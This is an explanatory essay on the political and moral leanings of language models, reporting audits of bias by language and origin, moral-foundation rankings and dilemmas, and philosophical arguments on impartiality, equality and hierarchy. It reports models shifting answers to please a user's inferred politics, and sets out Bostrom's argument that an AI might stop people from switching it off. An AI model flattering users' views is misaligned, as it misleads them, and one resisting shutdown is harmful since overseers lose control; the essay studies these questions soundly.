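A left-right score leaves out some large differences between models. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked two American and two Chinese models to write in English and Chinese about 60 issues from American and Chinese news, including gun violence, Taiwan, Tibet and the treatment of Uyghurs. Each model received 36,000 requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the responses by stance, as in the Swedish study. In this study, the researchers had compared Gemini's sorting with that of human readers on 500 texts, and it did well in both languages.

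The table shows how often the models wrote favourably or critically about issues concerning China. It combines texts that were wholly or mostly on one side.

| Model | Favourable, in English | Favourable, in Chinese | Critical, in English | Critical, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 11% | 31% | 33% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 12% | 22% | 40% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 16% | 38% | 34% | 15% |
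| Qwen-3 (China) | 13% | 39% | 27% | 11% |

All four models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. The shift was nearly as large for GPT-4o-mini, an American model, as for DeepSeek, so deliberate instruction by Chinese developers is unlikely to explain the whole effect. A simpler possibility is that Chinese-language text about China is more favourable than English-language text, and models reproduce the difference.

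On issues concerning the United States, the models' origin mattered more. DeepSeek's share of critical responses rose from 19% in English to 30% in Chinese, and Qwen's rose by about the same amount, while the two American models became slightly less critical. Across all issues, Lim and Röttger found that changing the language altered the models' stances a little more than changing the country of origin.

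The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may no longer hold. The result still shows that a single "orientation" can hide many differences. Two models could agree on taxes and abortion but disagree about who should govern Taiwan, and either could answer differently in another language.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

Most audits use an anonymous questioner, but real users often reveal something about their politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested whether this information changes models' answers. "Sycophancy" is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Without any information about the questioner, six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned left on three tests. When the questioner was a conservative Republican, they moved to the right. Across the models, shifts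 to the right were eight times as large as shifts to the left.

The models with the strongest initial lean also moved furthest. The paper interprets this to mean that the models have no fixed ideology and adapt to their audience. On this view, a model may give an anonymous researcher left-leaning answers partly because it treats the researcher as left-leaning. The result could also arise because a model that starts further left has more room to move right, and six models are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

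A larger experiment suggests that models adapt in very different ways. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six companies. Scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, for comparison, whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

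The systems differed most on abortion:

- GPT took a position and agreed with every kind of user.
- Gemma, a smaller model from Google, refused to take sides with anyone.
- Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, without adopting the conservatives' view.
- Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

All six systems agreed with the user about pizza. Timoneda concludes that their refusal to take sides on abortion is a policy, since they can clearly take sides on other topics. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave every user the same position. Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. It also adapted its answers on gun control to users who had not mentioned guns, apparently because it had inferred their general politics. An older version, Grok 3, had agreed with both liberals and conservatives on abortion,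 so this behaviour can change between releases.

Scripted users reveal their politics more clearly than real users usually do. Researchers at Princeton studied real accounts for the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the last four days before the American midterm elections of November 2026, 160 users in five states asked their own ChatGPT about the candidates for the Senate, the administration's record, local election news and how to vote. Each question was sent twice with the memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges then rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing which ones had used memory.

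With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or only about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Some individual changes were much larger: a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy received an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in just 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

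The project calls these results preliminary. They suggest that memory has a real but small effect for most people, at least compared with the difference between systems in Timoneda's experiment. That fits the two studies' designs, because a few old conversations are a weaker clue to someone's politics than a political remark made a moment earlier. The average also matters less to users than the answers they get, which may be far from it.

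### Care and fairness first

On moral questions, the models look more alike. Neuman and colleagues asked seven chat models in 2025 to rank the five moral foundations by importance. All seven put care first and fairness second. A later study, *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025), tested newer versions and one more model and found nearly the same result.

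| Model family | First study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Care, fairness, purity, loyalty, authority | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity |
| Meta's Llama | Care, fairness, purity, loyalty, authority | Care, fairness, authority, loyalty, purity |
| Perplexity | Care, fairness, purity, authority, loyalty | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity |
| Claude | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity | Care, fairness, authority, loyalty, purity |
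| Gemini | Care, fairness, purity, loyalty, authority | Fairness, care, loyalty, authority, purity |
| Mistral | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity |
| DeepSeek | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity |
| Grok | Not included | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity |

Only Gemini changed the order of its top places. The lower places were much less stable, with four models moving purity from third place to last. This could be because the models are newer or just because asking for a ranking gives uncertain results. The division between the two individualizing foundations and the three binding ones remained stable. Grok's ranking has the same division, despite its more conservative answers on some political topics.

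Models can rank a foundation low and still value it. According to Neuman and colleagues, the models valued authority when it was legitimate and loyalty when it helped people cooperate, but criticised loyalty that protects wrongdoers. They often ranked purity last, arguing that people can use talk of contamination to stigmatise outsiders. In giving these reasons, the models judge the binding foundations by whether they prevent harm, as many liberals would, whereas conservatives tend to regard them as important in their own right.

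The later study's definition of fairness included proportionality, so the rankings also don't show that the models are egalitarian. The rankings are based only on the models' descriptions of their own values.

The later study therefore also gave the models moral dilemmas. In the trolley problem, seven of the eight would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and Mistral's model declined to choose. Only Gemini would push someone off a bridge to save the five. Most of the others objected to killing a person directly or using someone as a means, so they weren't simply minimising deaths. All eight answered that a man was justified in stealing an overpriced drug to save his wife's life.

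Models looked less egalitarian when given a dilemma about a lifeboat with one person too many. Seven models chose to leave behind either the elderly grandmother or the artist, mostly because they judged them less useful for survival. Claude chose to leave behind an able-bodied sailor and offered to sacrifice itself. The seven models' choices show that a model can put care and fairness first and still rank people by their usefulness. The dilemma didn't explicitly offer drawing lots, so it is unclear whether the models would have preferred that.

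Asked to divide $100 with a second player who could reject the offer, the models offered between $25 and $57. Many considered how likely the other player was to accept, and Gemini offered more than half to maximise that chance, so these amounts don't measure generosity directly. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray, six models chose betrayal immediately and a seventh switched to it after checking the payoffs. Both games are textbook problems, so the models may have been reproducing standard solutions.

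In their first study, Neuman and colleagues also gave the seven models a dozen scales and issue batteries from political science. They compared the scores with each model's estimate of how a typical American would answer. ChatGPT and Perplexity were the most liberal, DeepSeek and Claude leaned moderately to the left, Mistral and Llama leaned slightly to the left, and Gemini had no measurable lean. One Pew Research Center index offers a liberal and a conservative answer on each of ten issues. ChatGPT gave the liberal answer on all ten, while Llama's answers balanced out to a score of exactly zero.

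One of these scales, system justification, measures how strongly someone defends the existing social order, for example by agreeing that people usually get what they deserve. All the models except Gemini scored lower than they estimated Americans would, by an average of 10 points on a 65-point scale. This scale comes closer than most of the other tests to measuring attitudes towards inequality. A low score shows doubt that existing inequalities are deserved, but someone with such doubts can still favour a different hierarchy.

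### What the models share and where they differ

When researchers force models to choose, the models give very similar answers. Barmettler compared 19 leading models, one from each family, on the Swiss voting-advice questionnaire. On the same agreement score used for parties, the models agreed with each other by 92.3% on average, compared with 88.6% for politicians within a single party. Neither the country a model came from nor whether its maker had published the parameters predicted its position. In 12 pairs of older and newer models, the newer one was further left in six and further right in six.

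Despite this similarity, positions can vary by topic. On 293 survey questions that clearly divide Democrats from Republicans, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found the six models closer to the Democrats on 75% to 82% and closer to the Republicans on the rest. Barmettler also cites earlier work in which models leaned left on the environment and welfare but right on law and order.

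The models differ more in how readily they take sides. Claude usually presented both sides when it had room, while GPT-5.5 more often expressed a preference. This difference doesn't necessarily reflect different political views, because a model that leans left and one that rarely takes a side could choose the same answers on a questionnaire. Gemini's results varied between studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most balanced model in the Post's test. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no lean on Neuman and colleagues' scales, but tied with DeepSeek-R1 for the furthest-left score on the Political Compass in the sycophancy audit. Model versions and questions differed between these studies, so any ranking of companies from left to right is unreliable.

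Grok is the main exception in the content of its views, though studies disagree about where to place it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some evaluations put it in the left-leaning majority, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. Grok 4.3 gave more left-leaning than right-leaning answers to the Post's broad set of American questions, but it was consistently more conservative than the others on migration, crime and gender in Sweden. A study with many questions about taxes and health care could therefore place Grok on the left, while one focused on immigration and gender could place the same version on the right.

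## Why might a mind without kin, tribe or nation favour equality?

One explanation for why models rank care and fairness first starts from what every language model seems to lack. The argument has four steps:

1. People favour their own because of kinship (they share genes with relatives) and coalition (they depend on allies).
2. A language model has neither relatives nor allies.
3. A mind without favourites gives equal weight to everyone's interests.
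4. Giving equal weight to everyone's interests leads to egalitarian politics.

Even if models lack attachments, the conclusion depends on the last two steps, and both are open to serious objections.

The strongest published version of this argument comes at the end of Neuman and colleagues' study of seven chat models. A model has no gender, class or ethnicity in the way a person does, so they suggest that it tends "to adopt the role of the every-person" and looks for the best outcome for all concerned. They compare this with the "veil of ignorance" in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own race, class, gender or talents, and so couldn't choose rules to favour themselves.

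Critics have called the thought experiment impractical because people can't set aside who they are. Neuman and colleagues think AI could go further, since it can combine the experience of a vast number of people, but they say models are "not quite there yet" because the training data are incomplete and unrepresentative.

The paper offers this as an interpretation and did not test it. One of the causes it lists, the dominance of universalist theories in academic ethics, competes with the veil-of-ignorance explanation, because a model trained on a lot of Rawls could reason like him just because of that training.

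Answers from two of the models, Gemini and DeepSeek, started from a similar premise but reached different conclusions. According to Gemini's answer, human ideology is intertwined with identity, social groups and emotions, which an AI doesn't have, and its lack of identity is a reason to avoid taking sides. According to DeepSeek's answer, an AI lacks the motivated reasoning that may make people less anxious about inequality, and this explains why DeepSeek defended the existing social order less than a typical American would. Such self-descriptions are weak evidence about causes.

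### The point of view of the universe

The idea of judging from no particular position is much older than AI. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, considered it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He made an exception where helping one person is likely to do more good than helping another, so his principle allows very unequal shares.

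Sidgwick needed a second principle, that a rational being ought to aim at good in general and not just at a part of it. Without it, someone could agree that two strangers matter equally and help neither. He derived the duty of benevolence from the two principles. A lack of favourites might lead a mind to accept that everyone's good matters equally, but it provides no obvious reason to aim at good in general.

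Impartial aims can be compatible with favouring particular people. Sidgwick thought that people who aim at the universal good should still mainly help a limited number of others, generally those closest to them. A model that followed this view could value all children's welfare equally and still advise a father to look after his own children first.

While Sidgwick relied on intuition, Singer tried to explain in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) how animals that favour their relatives could come to think impartially. Early humans helped their kin and those who returned favours. Once they could talk, they could also ask each other for reasons. Someone who takes other people's nuts but lets nobody take hers has to justify the difference. The group won't accept "because it benefits me", so she needs a reason that others could accept.

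Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it can't tell how far it will take them. If "it benefits me" is a bad reason within the group, "it benefits my group" is a bad reason between groups. Moral concern therefore tends to extend from family and tribe to nation, then to all humans, and finally to every animal that can feel pleasure or pain. Singer expected the same tendency in rational, social beings "in some remote galaxy", although the forces holding it back might be stronger or weaker there.

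This comes close to a prediction about artificial minds, since a mind without kin might have less holding it back from impartiality. But the beings in Singer's account become impartial because they have to justify themselves to each other, and a lack of relatives doesn't create that pressure. A chatbot is in a somewhat similar position because it answers people from every country and party, and an answer that openly favoured one group would annoy the rest. If that pressure makes models impartial, their impartiality comes from the job they do and the companies that train them for it.

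The step from giving reasons to weighing interests equally is also disputed. "Never lie" is a disinterested rule too, and it doesn't require adding up interests. Singer replies that such a rule needs some basis. It could serve everyone's interests, in which case equal weighting is the real principle. It could be a personal preference, which should count no more than other preferences. Or it could be a moral truth independent of anyone's preferences, an idea he found mysterious. But in the preface to the 2011 edition, he wrote that he had become more open to objective truth in ethics, which makes this last possibility harder to dismiss.

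### Dividing 100 units

A simple calculation shows what equal weight does and doesn't imply. Suppose a mind divides 100 units of money between a relative, who gets x, and a stranger, who gets the rest. Each person's welfare is the natural logarithm of what they receive, so every extra unit adds less than the one before. The mind counts the relative's welfare w times as much as the stranger's and maximises

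w ln(x) + ln(100 − x).

The best split is the one at which an extra unit would add the same weighted welfare on either side:

w / x = 1 / (100 − x), so x = 100w / (w + 1).

If w = 4, the relative gets 80 units and the stranger 20. Setting w = 1 removes the favouritism, which in this case produces equality, with 50 units each.

But this result depends on the logarithm. Suppose instead that welfare rises in a straight line, and that one recipient gains 2 points per unit and the other 1. Total welfare is then

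2x + (100 − x) = 100 + x,

which is highest when x = 100. The impartial answer is to give everything to the person who gains more. That produces 200 points of welfare, compared with 150 for an equal split.

| Weight on each person | How welfare grows | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| First person counts four times as much | Each unit adds less than the last | 80 / 20 |
| Equal | Each unit adds less than the last | 50 / 50 |
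| Equal | As above, but the first person gets twice the welfare from any amount | 67 / 33 |
| Equal | Straight line, and the first person gains twice as much per unit | 100 / 0 |
| Equal | Straight line, with the same gain for both | Any split |

A mind would also choose the 67/33 split if it counted the first person twice as much as the second (w = 2). Someone who saw only the split couldn't tell favouritism from an impartial judgement about who benefits more.

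Impartiality leads to equal shares only if there are also diminishing returns. These are plausible for money, since £100 usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Diminishing returns can also justify unequal payments. If one person has 20 units and another has 100, a mind that weighs them equally and has 100 more to give out will give 90 to the poorer and 10 to the richer, so that both end up with 110. This is a standard argument for redistribution, and it gives some support to the step from weighing people equally to favouring egalitarian politics.

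With other goods, weighing everyone's interests equally can widen the gap between people. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi imagined two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. He also imagined a society that can spend its spare resources either on advanced teaching for a brilliant mathematician or on training for someone with a severe learning disability, who might learn to tie his shoelaces. In both cases, Harsanyi would help the person who gains more, who is also the one already better off.

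### Behind the veil of ignorance

Harsanyi used a device like Rawls's veil in papers from 1953 and 1955, before Rawls first published on it in 1957. The two men agreed that people should choose the rules without knowing who they would be, but disagreed about how those people would choose.

In Rawls's version, they don't know how likely they are to end up in any particular position. He argued that they would follow the maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst possible result, and so prefer the society whose worst-off member does best. In Harsanyi's version, they know they have an equal chance of being anyone, so they choose the society with the highest expected welfare. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, quotes his conclusion that social welfare is the "arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society".

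The two rules can disagree even about a society of three people. In this example, the numbers are levels of welfare.

| Society | Worst-off person | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 20 | 40 |

Maximin ranks the equal society above the unequal one, and averaging does the reverse. Both rules are impartial, because neither ranking depends on which of the three people gets the 20.

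Maximin doesn't always favour equality either. It ranks (31, 40, 60) above (30, 30, 30), because the worst-off person has 31 instead of 30. Rawls also described a version that breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off, and it ranks (30, 40, 60) above (30, 30, 30).

If the numbers in the table were incomes instead of welfare, diminishing returns would make the unequal society less attractive, but perhaps not by enough. If welfare is logarithmic in income, the unequal society still has the higher average welfare, the same as if everyone in it earned about 36. The equal society has a slightly higher average if returns diminish much faster, for example if welfare equals −1/x² for an income of x. An impartial mind that accepts diminishing returns may therefore still reject equality when it makes the total smaller.

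Harsanyi considered maximin irrational. He imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid local job and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so a person following maximin would have to refuse it, however safe the plane, and by the same reasoning could never cross a street.

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguishes maximin as a standard of fair distribution sharply from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and says his reasons for the first don't depend on the second. So the Chicago example alone doesn't refute him. The examples of the patients and the mathematician are more direct objections, because they concern the distribution itself. Rawls accepted such implications, arguing that sacrificing one person's interests because others gain more treats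 that person merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that giving medicine to the patient who needs it more doesn't use the other patient as a means, and that the objection would apply even more strongly to ignoring a great need for the sake of a trivial one.

Neuman and colleagues link their "every-person" to both Rawls and Sidgwick, but Rawls meant his theory as an alternative to Sidgwick's utilitarian tradition. Looking for "the best outcome for all concerned" sounds more like Sidgwick or Harsanyi, whose principles favour equality only when it produces more good overall. Harsanyi thought that his theory and Rawls's would have similar practical implications in most situations, so everyday policy questions may not reveal which one a model's answers fit. Researchers would need cases where the two differ, such as Harsanyi's example of the two patients.

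The veil also works differently for a model. Rawls's people are self-interested, and they care about the worst-off because they may turn out to be among them. A language model has no future place in the society, and it knows a great deal about every position in it. Neuman and colleagues concede that models are "far from ignorant". Rawls derived impartiality from self-interest combined with ignorance. If a model has neither, his argument gives it no reason to protect anyone.

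### Without kin, why help anyone?

Biology provides a sharper version of this problem. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, natural selection favours helping another individual when

rB > C.

B is the benefit to the recipient and C the cost to the helper, both measured in surviving offspring. The relatedness r is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and close to 0 for strangers. Suppose B is 10 and C is 2. For a full sibling, rB is 5, so selection favours helping. For a first cousin, rB is 1.25, which is too little. If r is 0, rB is 0 however large B is, so it can never exceed C.

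A being unrelated to everyone (r = 0) has no kin-based reason to help anybody. It treats people alike only in being equally indifferent to them all. Taking away kinship removes the extra concern for siblings without adding any for strangers.

The allocation example hides this because it assumes that the mind cares about the stranger at all. Give the relative and the stranger separate weights, a and b:

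a ln(x) + b ln(100 − x).

With weights of 4 and 1, the mind favours the relative. If it gave both people a weight of 4, or both a weight of 1, it would split the money 50/50. But if it gave both a weight of 0, the formula would equal 0 for every split, and the mind would have no reason to prefer one to another. Very small weights cause a similar problem if the mind has another use for the money. If that use has a weight of 1 and each person a weight of 0.01, each person gets about 1 unit and the other use gets 98. The two people receive equal shares, but few people would call this egalitarian politics.

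Hamilton's rule concerns which genes spread, and natural selection didn't produce a language model's parameters, so the rule can't show that models are indifferent. It doesn't settle what motivates people either. Singer points out that evolved beings can care sincerely about others, and that millions of people use contraception although it defeats the evolutionary purpose of sex. The rule shows only that a lack of kin doesn't create concern for strangers, so that concern must have another source.

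Reciprocity is one possible reason. Helping a stranger can benefit the helper if the favour is likely enough to be returned. If the helper gives up 2 units of benefit and would gain 10 from a returned favour, the chance of return must be above 20%, whether or not the two are related. Singer describes how such exchanges lead to gratitude, friendship and hostility to cheats, which together look much like a sense of fairness.

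But reciprocity favours people who can give something back. Singer gives the example of France, which once confiscated the property of foreigners who died owning land there. The revolutionary assembly abolished this rule in 1790 in the name of human brotherhood, but Napoleon's legal code then limited the change to citizens of countries that treated the French equally well. France removed the restriction in 1819. Napoleon's version was fair as an exchange, but it left out people whose governments offered nothing in return. Reciprocity also requires future contact, which a chatbot in a single conversation may not have.

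Reasoning is the other candidate, and Singer's escalator shows how it might lead to giving everyone's interests equal weight. Singer discusses an objection from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that reason can guide existing desires but can't create new ones. If Hume was right, a mind with no concern for others could accept Singer's argument and still not care. Singer says he is asking which morality a group of reasoning beings would choose, and treats what is rational for an individual as a separate question.

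This may be enough to explain the answers that researchers have measured. Answering a questionnaire requires a judgement, and a model can judge impartially without being moved by anyone's suffering. The argument is therefore a more plausible explanation of what models write than of what they would do when helping someone conflicted with another goal.

### Would care disappear too?

Missing attachments can't by themselves explain why models rank care and fairness first. Moral foundations theory traces loyalty to coalitions, which a model lacks, but it also traces care to mammals' attachment to their young, and a model has no young. The theory gives the other three foundations biological origins too. If lacking the biology behind a value meant lacking the value, a model should lack all five.

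One reply to this objection is that models learn care from text. People have written a great deal about comforting children and treating the sick, and a model can learn to respond in the same way without having been a parent or a child. But text is also full of patriotism, obedience and piety, so if a model can learn care this way, it can learn loyalty too. The explanation for how it ranks these values then lies in the text or in later training, rather than in the missing biology.

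A modified version of the argument may still hold. Loyalty is usually to a particular group. Swedes who write about it often mean loyalty to Sweden, Poles mean Poland, and football fans mean their own club. A model that learns from all of them learns conflicting loyalties, and has no nationality of its own that would lead it to favour one. But writers who describe an injured child mostly agree that the child should be helped. Training on many people's writing could therefore preserve care better than loyalty to any one group.

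If this version is right, models should approve of loyalty in general but favour no group themselves. For example, a model might encourage a soldier to stand by her unit, whichever army she is in. But the loyalties would cancel out completely only if the groups were equally represented, and Neuman and colleagues describe the training text as disproportionately urban, college-educated and Western. This version also does little to explain why models rank authority low, since writers in many countries agree that children should respect their parents.

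Comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B provides a rough test of whether having no relatives leads a model to favour equality. When Neuman and colleagues gave both versions a set of statements about women, such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men", the base model strongly agreed with every one and the chat model disagreed with every one. Neither version has relatives, so that lack can't explain the difference between them.

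A defender could reply that a base model writes in the voices of people who have families and countries, so the lack of attachments matters only once the model speaks as an AI. That is reasonable, but it makes post-training an essential part of the explanation. The evidence from this one pair of small models is also weak, since the base model may have agreed regardless of the content.

### From equal weight to left-wing policy

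Even a mind that gave everyone's interests equal weight might not hold centre-left views. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, an extra £1 is worth 50 times as much to someone living on £1,000 a year as to someone living on £50,000. A mind with no nation should therefore care far more about poverty abroad than about most spending in rich countries. Singer makes a similar point about food, asking what kind of brother would waste so much of it while his siblings were hungry. When he was writing, the average American accounted for about 2,000 pounds of grain a year, mostly by eating meat from grain-fed animals, and the average Indian for about 450.

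Centre-left parties defend welfare states that mainly serve their own citizens, and few give animal suffering the weight that Singer does. If models' politics came mainly from their lack of attachments, models should give much more weight to foreigners and animals than ordinary centre-left voters do. Their support for a national minimum wage or public health insurance can't show that they do, because someone who cares only about fellow citizens could support both.

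On other issues, the main dispute is about whose interests count. Many opponents of abortion argue that a fetus has interests that deserve equal weight, while Singer counts only the interests of beings that can feel. Both sides could be impartial between everyone they include and still disagree about the law.

Giving interests equal weight also doesn't require equal treatment. Singer says that a human and a mouse have an equal claim only where their interests are similar, as in avoiding pain, and that humans have interests in ideas and future plans that mice lack. In his example of the nuts, a warrior can claim a bigger share on apparently impartial grounds, as long as he accepts that anyone who fights equally well deserves the same share.

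## Could such a mind favour hierarchy instead?

The warrior in Singer's example doesn't appeal to his family or tribe, so his argument for a bigger share doesn't depend on group loyalty. Neither do several older arguments for hierarchy. A mind with no group has none of its own to favour, but it could still rank people by their knowledge, achievements or mental capacities.

### Ranking groups and ranking individuals

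In *Social Dominance* (1999), the psychologists Jim Sidanius and Felicia Pratto distinguish two kinds of hierarchy. In an individual-based hierarchy, people owe their position to their own abilities, such as a talent for leadership. In a group-based hierarchy, they owe it to belonging to a group, such as a race, caste or religion. Their social dominance theory tries to explain why societies keep producing group-based hierarchies.

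According to social dominance theory, hierarchies last partly because people accept ideas that justify them. The theory calls these ideas "legitimizing myths", whether or not they are true. Belief in merit can be one of them. If good schools mostly admit the children of the rich, ranking people by exam results largely reproduces the ranking by family wealth while appearing to rank them by ability.

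The SDO scale grew out of this work, and its items concern only groups. Someone who thinks that only the best surgeons should operate, and that they should earn far more than porters, could still reject every ranking of groups. A low SDO score therefore wouldn't show that a model opposes ranking individuals. A lack of loyalties doesn't guarantee a low score either, since a foreigner with no place in a caste system might still believe that it keeps the peace.

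### Rule by those who know

Plato's *Republic*, from the fourth century BC, compares a democratic city to a ship. The owner is strong but slightly deaf and short-sighted, and knows little about sailing. The sailors fight over the helm although none has learned navigation, and they dismiss the one real navigator as a stargazer. Plato thought that ruling, like navigation, requires knowledge, and that the few who have it should rule for the good of the whole city.

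Plato deliberately kept these rulers from forming some of the attachments that language models lack. They own no private property, and they don't know which children are their own, so they can't favour them. Rank depends on ability rather than birth, so a ruler's child with the wrong abilities joins the farmers and craftsmen, and a gifted child of farmers or craftsmen moves up. In Plato's city, having no family ties helps qualify someone to rule, but it doesn't make the rulers egalitarians.

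The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a modern version, which he calls epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016). A defendant could reasonably object to a jury that ignored the evidence or didn't understand it. Brennan argues that citizens have a similar claim to competent voters, because voters also make decisions that others have to live with. He considers several arrangements, including a test for voters, extra votes for the well informed, and a council of experts with a veto.

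One reply, which David Estlund makes in *Democratic Authority* (2008), is that being right doesn't give someone the authority to command. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to make him eat it. John Stuart Mill gave another reply, even though he favoured extra votes for the educated. He argued that people's interests are safe only when they can stand up for those interests themselves. Tax experts, for example, may know little about living on benefits.

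Egalitarians can also question whether a few experts would decide better. Suppose 10,001 people vote independently on two options, and each has a 51% chance of picking the better one. The majority will pick it about 98% of the time, more often than an expert who is right 90% of the time. But if each voter's chance is 49%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Brennan thinks voters' mistakes on many questions lean in the same direction, in which case adding voters doesn't cancel them out.

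These objections concern authority, protection and accuracy. None of them is that Plato or Brennan favours his own group, so an impartial mind could still side with either.

### Merit and excellence

Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that the best flutes should go to the best flute players, not to those with the noblest parents. This principle, which is close to proportionality in moral foundations theory, applies the same standard to everyone but produces unequal shares.

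Rawls objected that nobody deserves their natural talents or the family that helped develop them. He made the same objection to rewarding effort, since even the willingness to make an effort owes a lot to upbringing. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer accepts that the best player may deserve the best flute, but denies that this entitles her to better medical care or more votes. On this view, people can be ranked separately in many areas of life without forming a class of superior people.

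Perfectionism gives priority to the highest achievements in fields such as art and science. In an 1874 essay on Schopenhauer, Nietzsche wrote that humanity's task was to produce great individuals, and that other people's lives gained value by serving this end. A perfectionist might fund Harsanyi's brilliant mathematician for the sake of the mathematics, even if someone else would benefit more from the money.

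Rawls argued that people behind the veil of ignorance wouldn't give up their liberty for a standard of excellence that they might turn out not to share. Even a perfectionist who cared only about mathematics would also have a practical reason to teach all children well, since nobody can tell which of them will become great mathematicians. That supports wide access to schools, though not equal rewards afterwards.

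### Moral status and mental capacity

In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that beings with greater psychological capacities have a higher moral status, so the same harm or benefit counts for more when it happens to them. He rejects Singer's view that the same pain matters equally in a mouse and a person.

Many people find this attractive because it ranks humans above mice. But it could also rank a more capable artificial mind above humans. Suppose a unit of welfare counted ten times as much in that mind as in a person. An impartial judge would then take one unit from each of nine people to give the artificial mind one unit. In the earlier division of 100 units, the judge would give it about 91. A human with no loyalty to machines would have to reach the same result if they accepted the weights.

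An egalitarian can first deny that performance is the capacity that matters. A system might outperform people at mathematics, law and medicine without feeling anything, in which case it would have no welfare to weigh. Thomas Jefferson made a related point about power in an 1809 letter, writing that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people or their property.

This reply won't work if the system also has richer experiences than people do. The main alternative is a threshold. On this view, everyone above a certain level of mental capacity has full moral status, so a genius, an average person and the machine all count the same. Rawls compared this to a circle, where all the points inside are equally inside even though some are nearer the centre. Critics ask why there should be only one threshold, and why it should lie just where humans pass it. A low threshold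 would admit many animals, while a high one would exclude some people with severe cognitive disabilities.

Kagan accepts that a being with greater capacities than ours could have a higher moral status. For practical purposes, he prefers to divide status into a few broad levels, so that ordinary differences between people don't affect it. This protects equality between most people, but leaves open whether a much more capable system would rank above them.

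### Does intelligence settle the question?

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If the thesis is true, we can't rely on a sufficiently intelligent mind to work out which of these arguments is right and then act on it.

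Bostrom compares artificial minds with aliens. An intelligent alien from a social species might well show in-group loyalty and resent free-riders, since it would have evolved under pressures like those on humans. An artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things". Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. This mind would have no favourites, but it would also have no reason to want equality or hierarchy, and it would use its intelligence to count better.

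The same mind might still seek control over people. Bostrom's second thesis is that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as surviving and keeping their final goals unchanged. If people threatened to switch off the sand-counter, it would have a reason to stop them. The result could look like a hierarchy with the machine at the top, even though it placed no value on rank.

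In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. One of his examples is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The reward could be for anything, including reducing inequality or increasing it. AIXI is impossible to build, but Armstrong argues that real agents with almost any goal are physically possible.

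Moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, can object that a very intelligent being would discover these facts just as it would discover facts about physics. If understanding a moral fact motivates people to act on it, enough intelligence would lead to the right goals. Bostrom replies that an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

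A realist may answer that Bostrom has protected his thesis by defining intelligence narrowly. If moral facts are part of reality, a mind that can't grasp them doesn't fully understand reality. The disagreement is partly about what "intelligence" should mean. But even if the realist is right, an argument for equality would still have to show that the moral facts are egalitarian. Plato was a realist about the good, and he concluded that those who knew it should rule.

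The thesis is also limited to which minds are possible, and doesn't cover which are likely. Bostrom notes that a copy of a human brain might inherit its owner's motivations. Training a language model on human writing also makes some goals and opinions much more likely than others, even though the model isn't a copy of a brain. Researchers have to test models to find out which ones.

### Authoritarian statements in English and Mandarin

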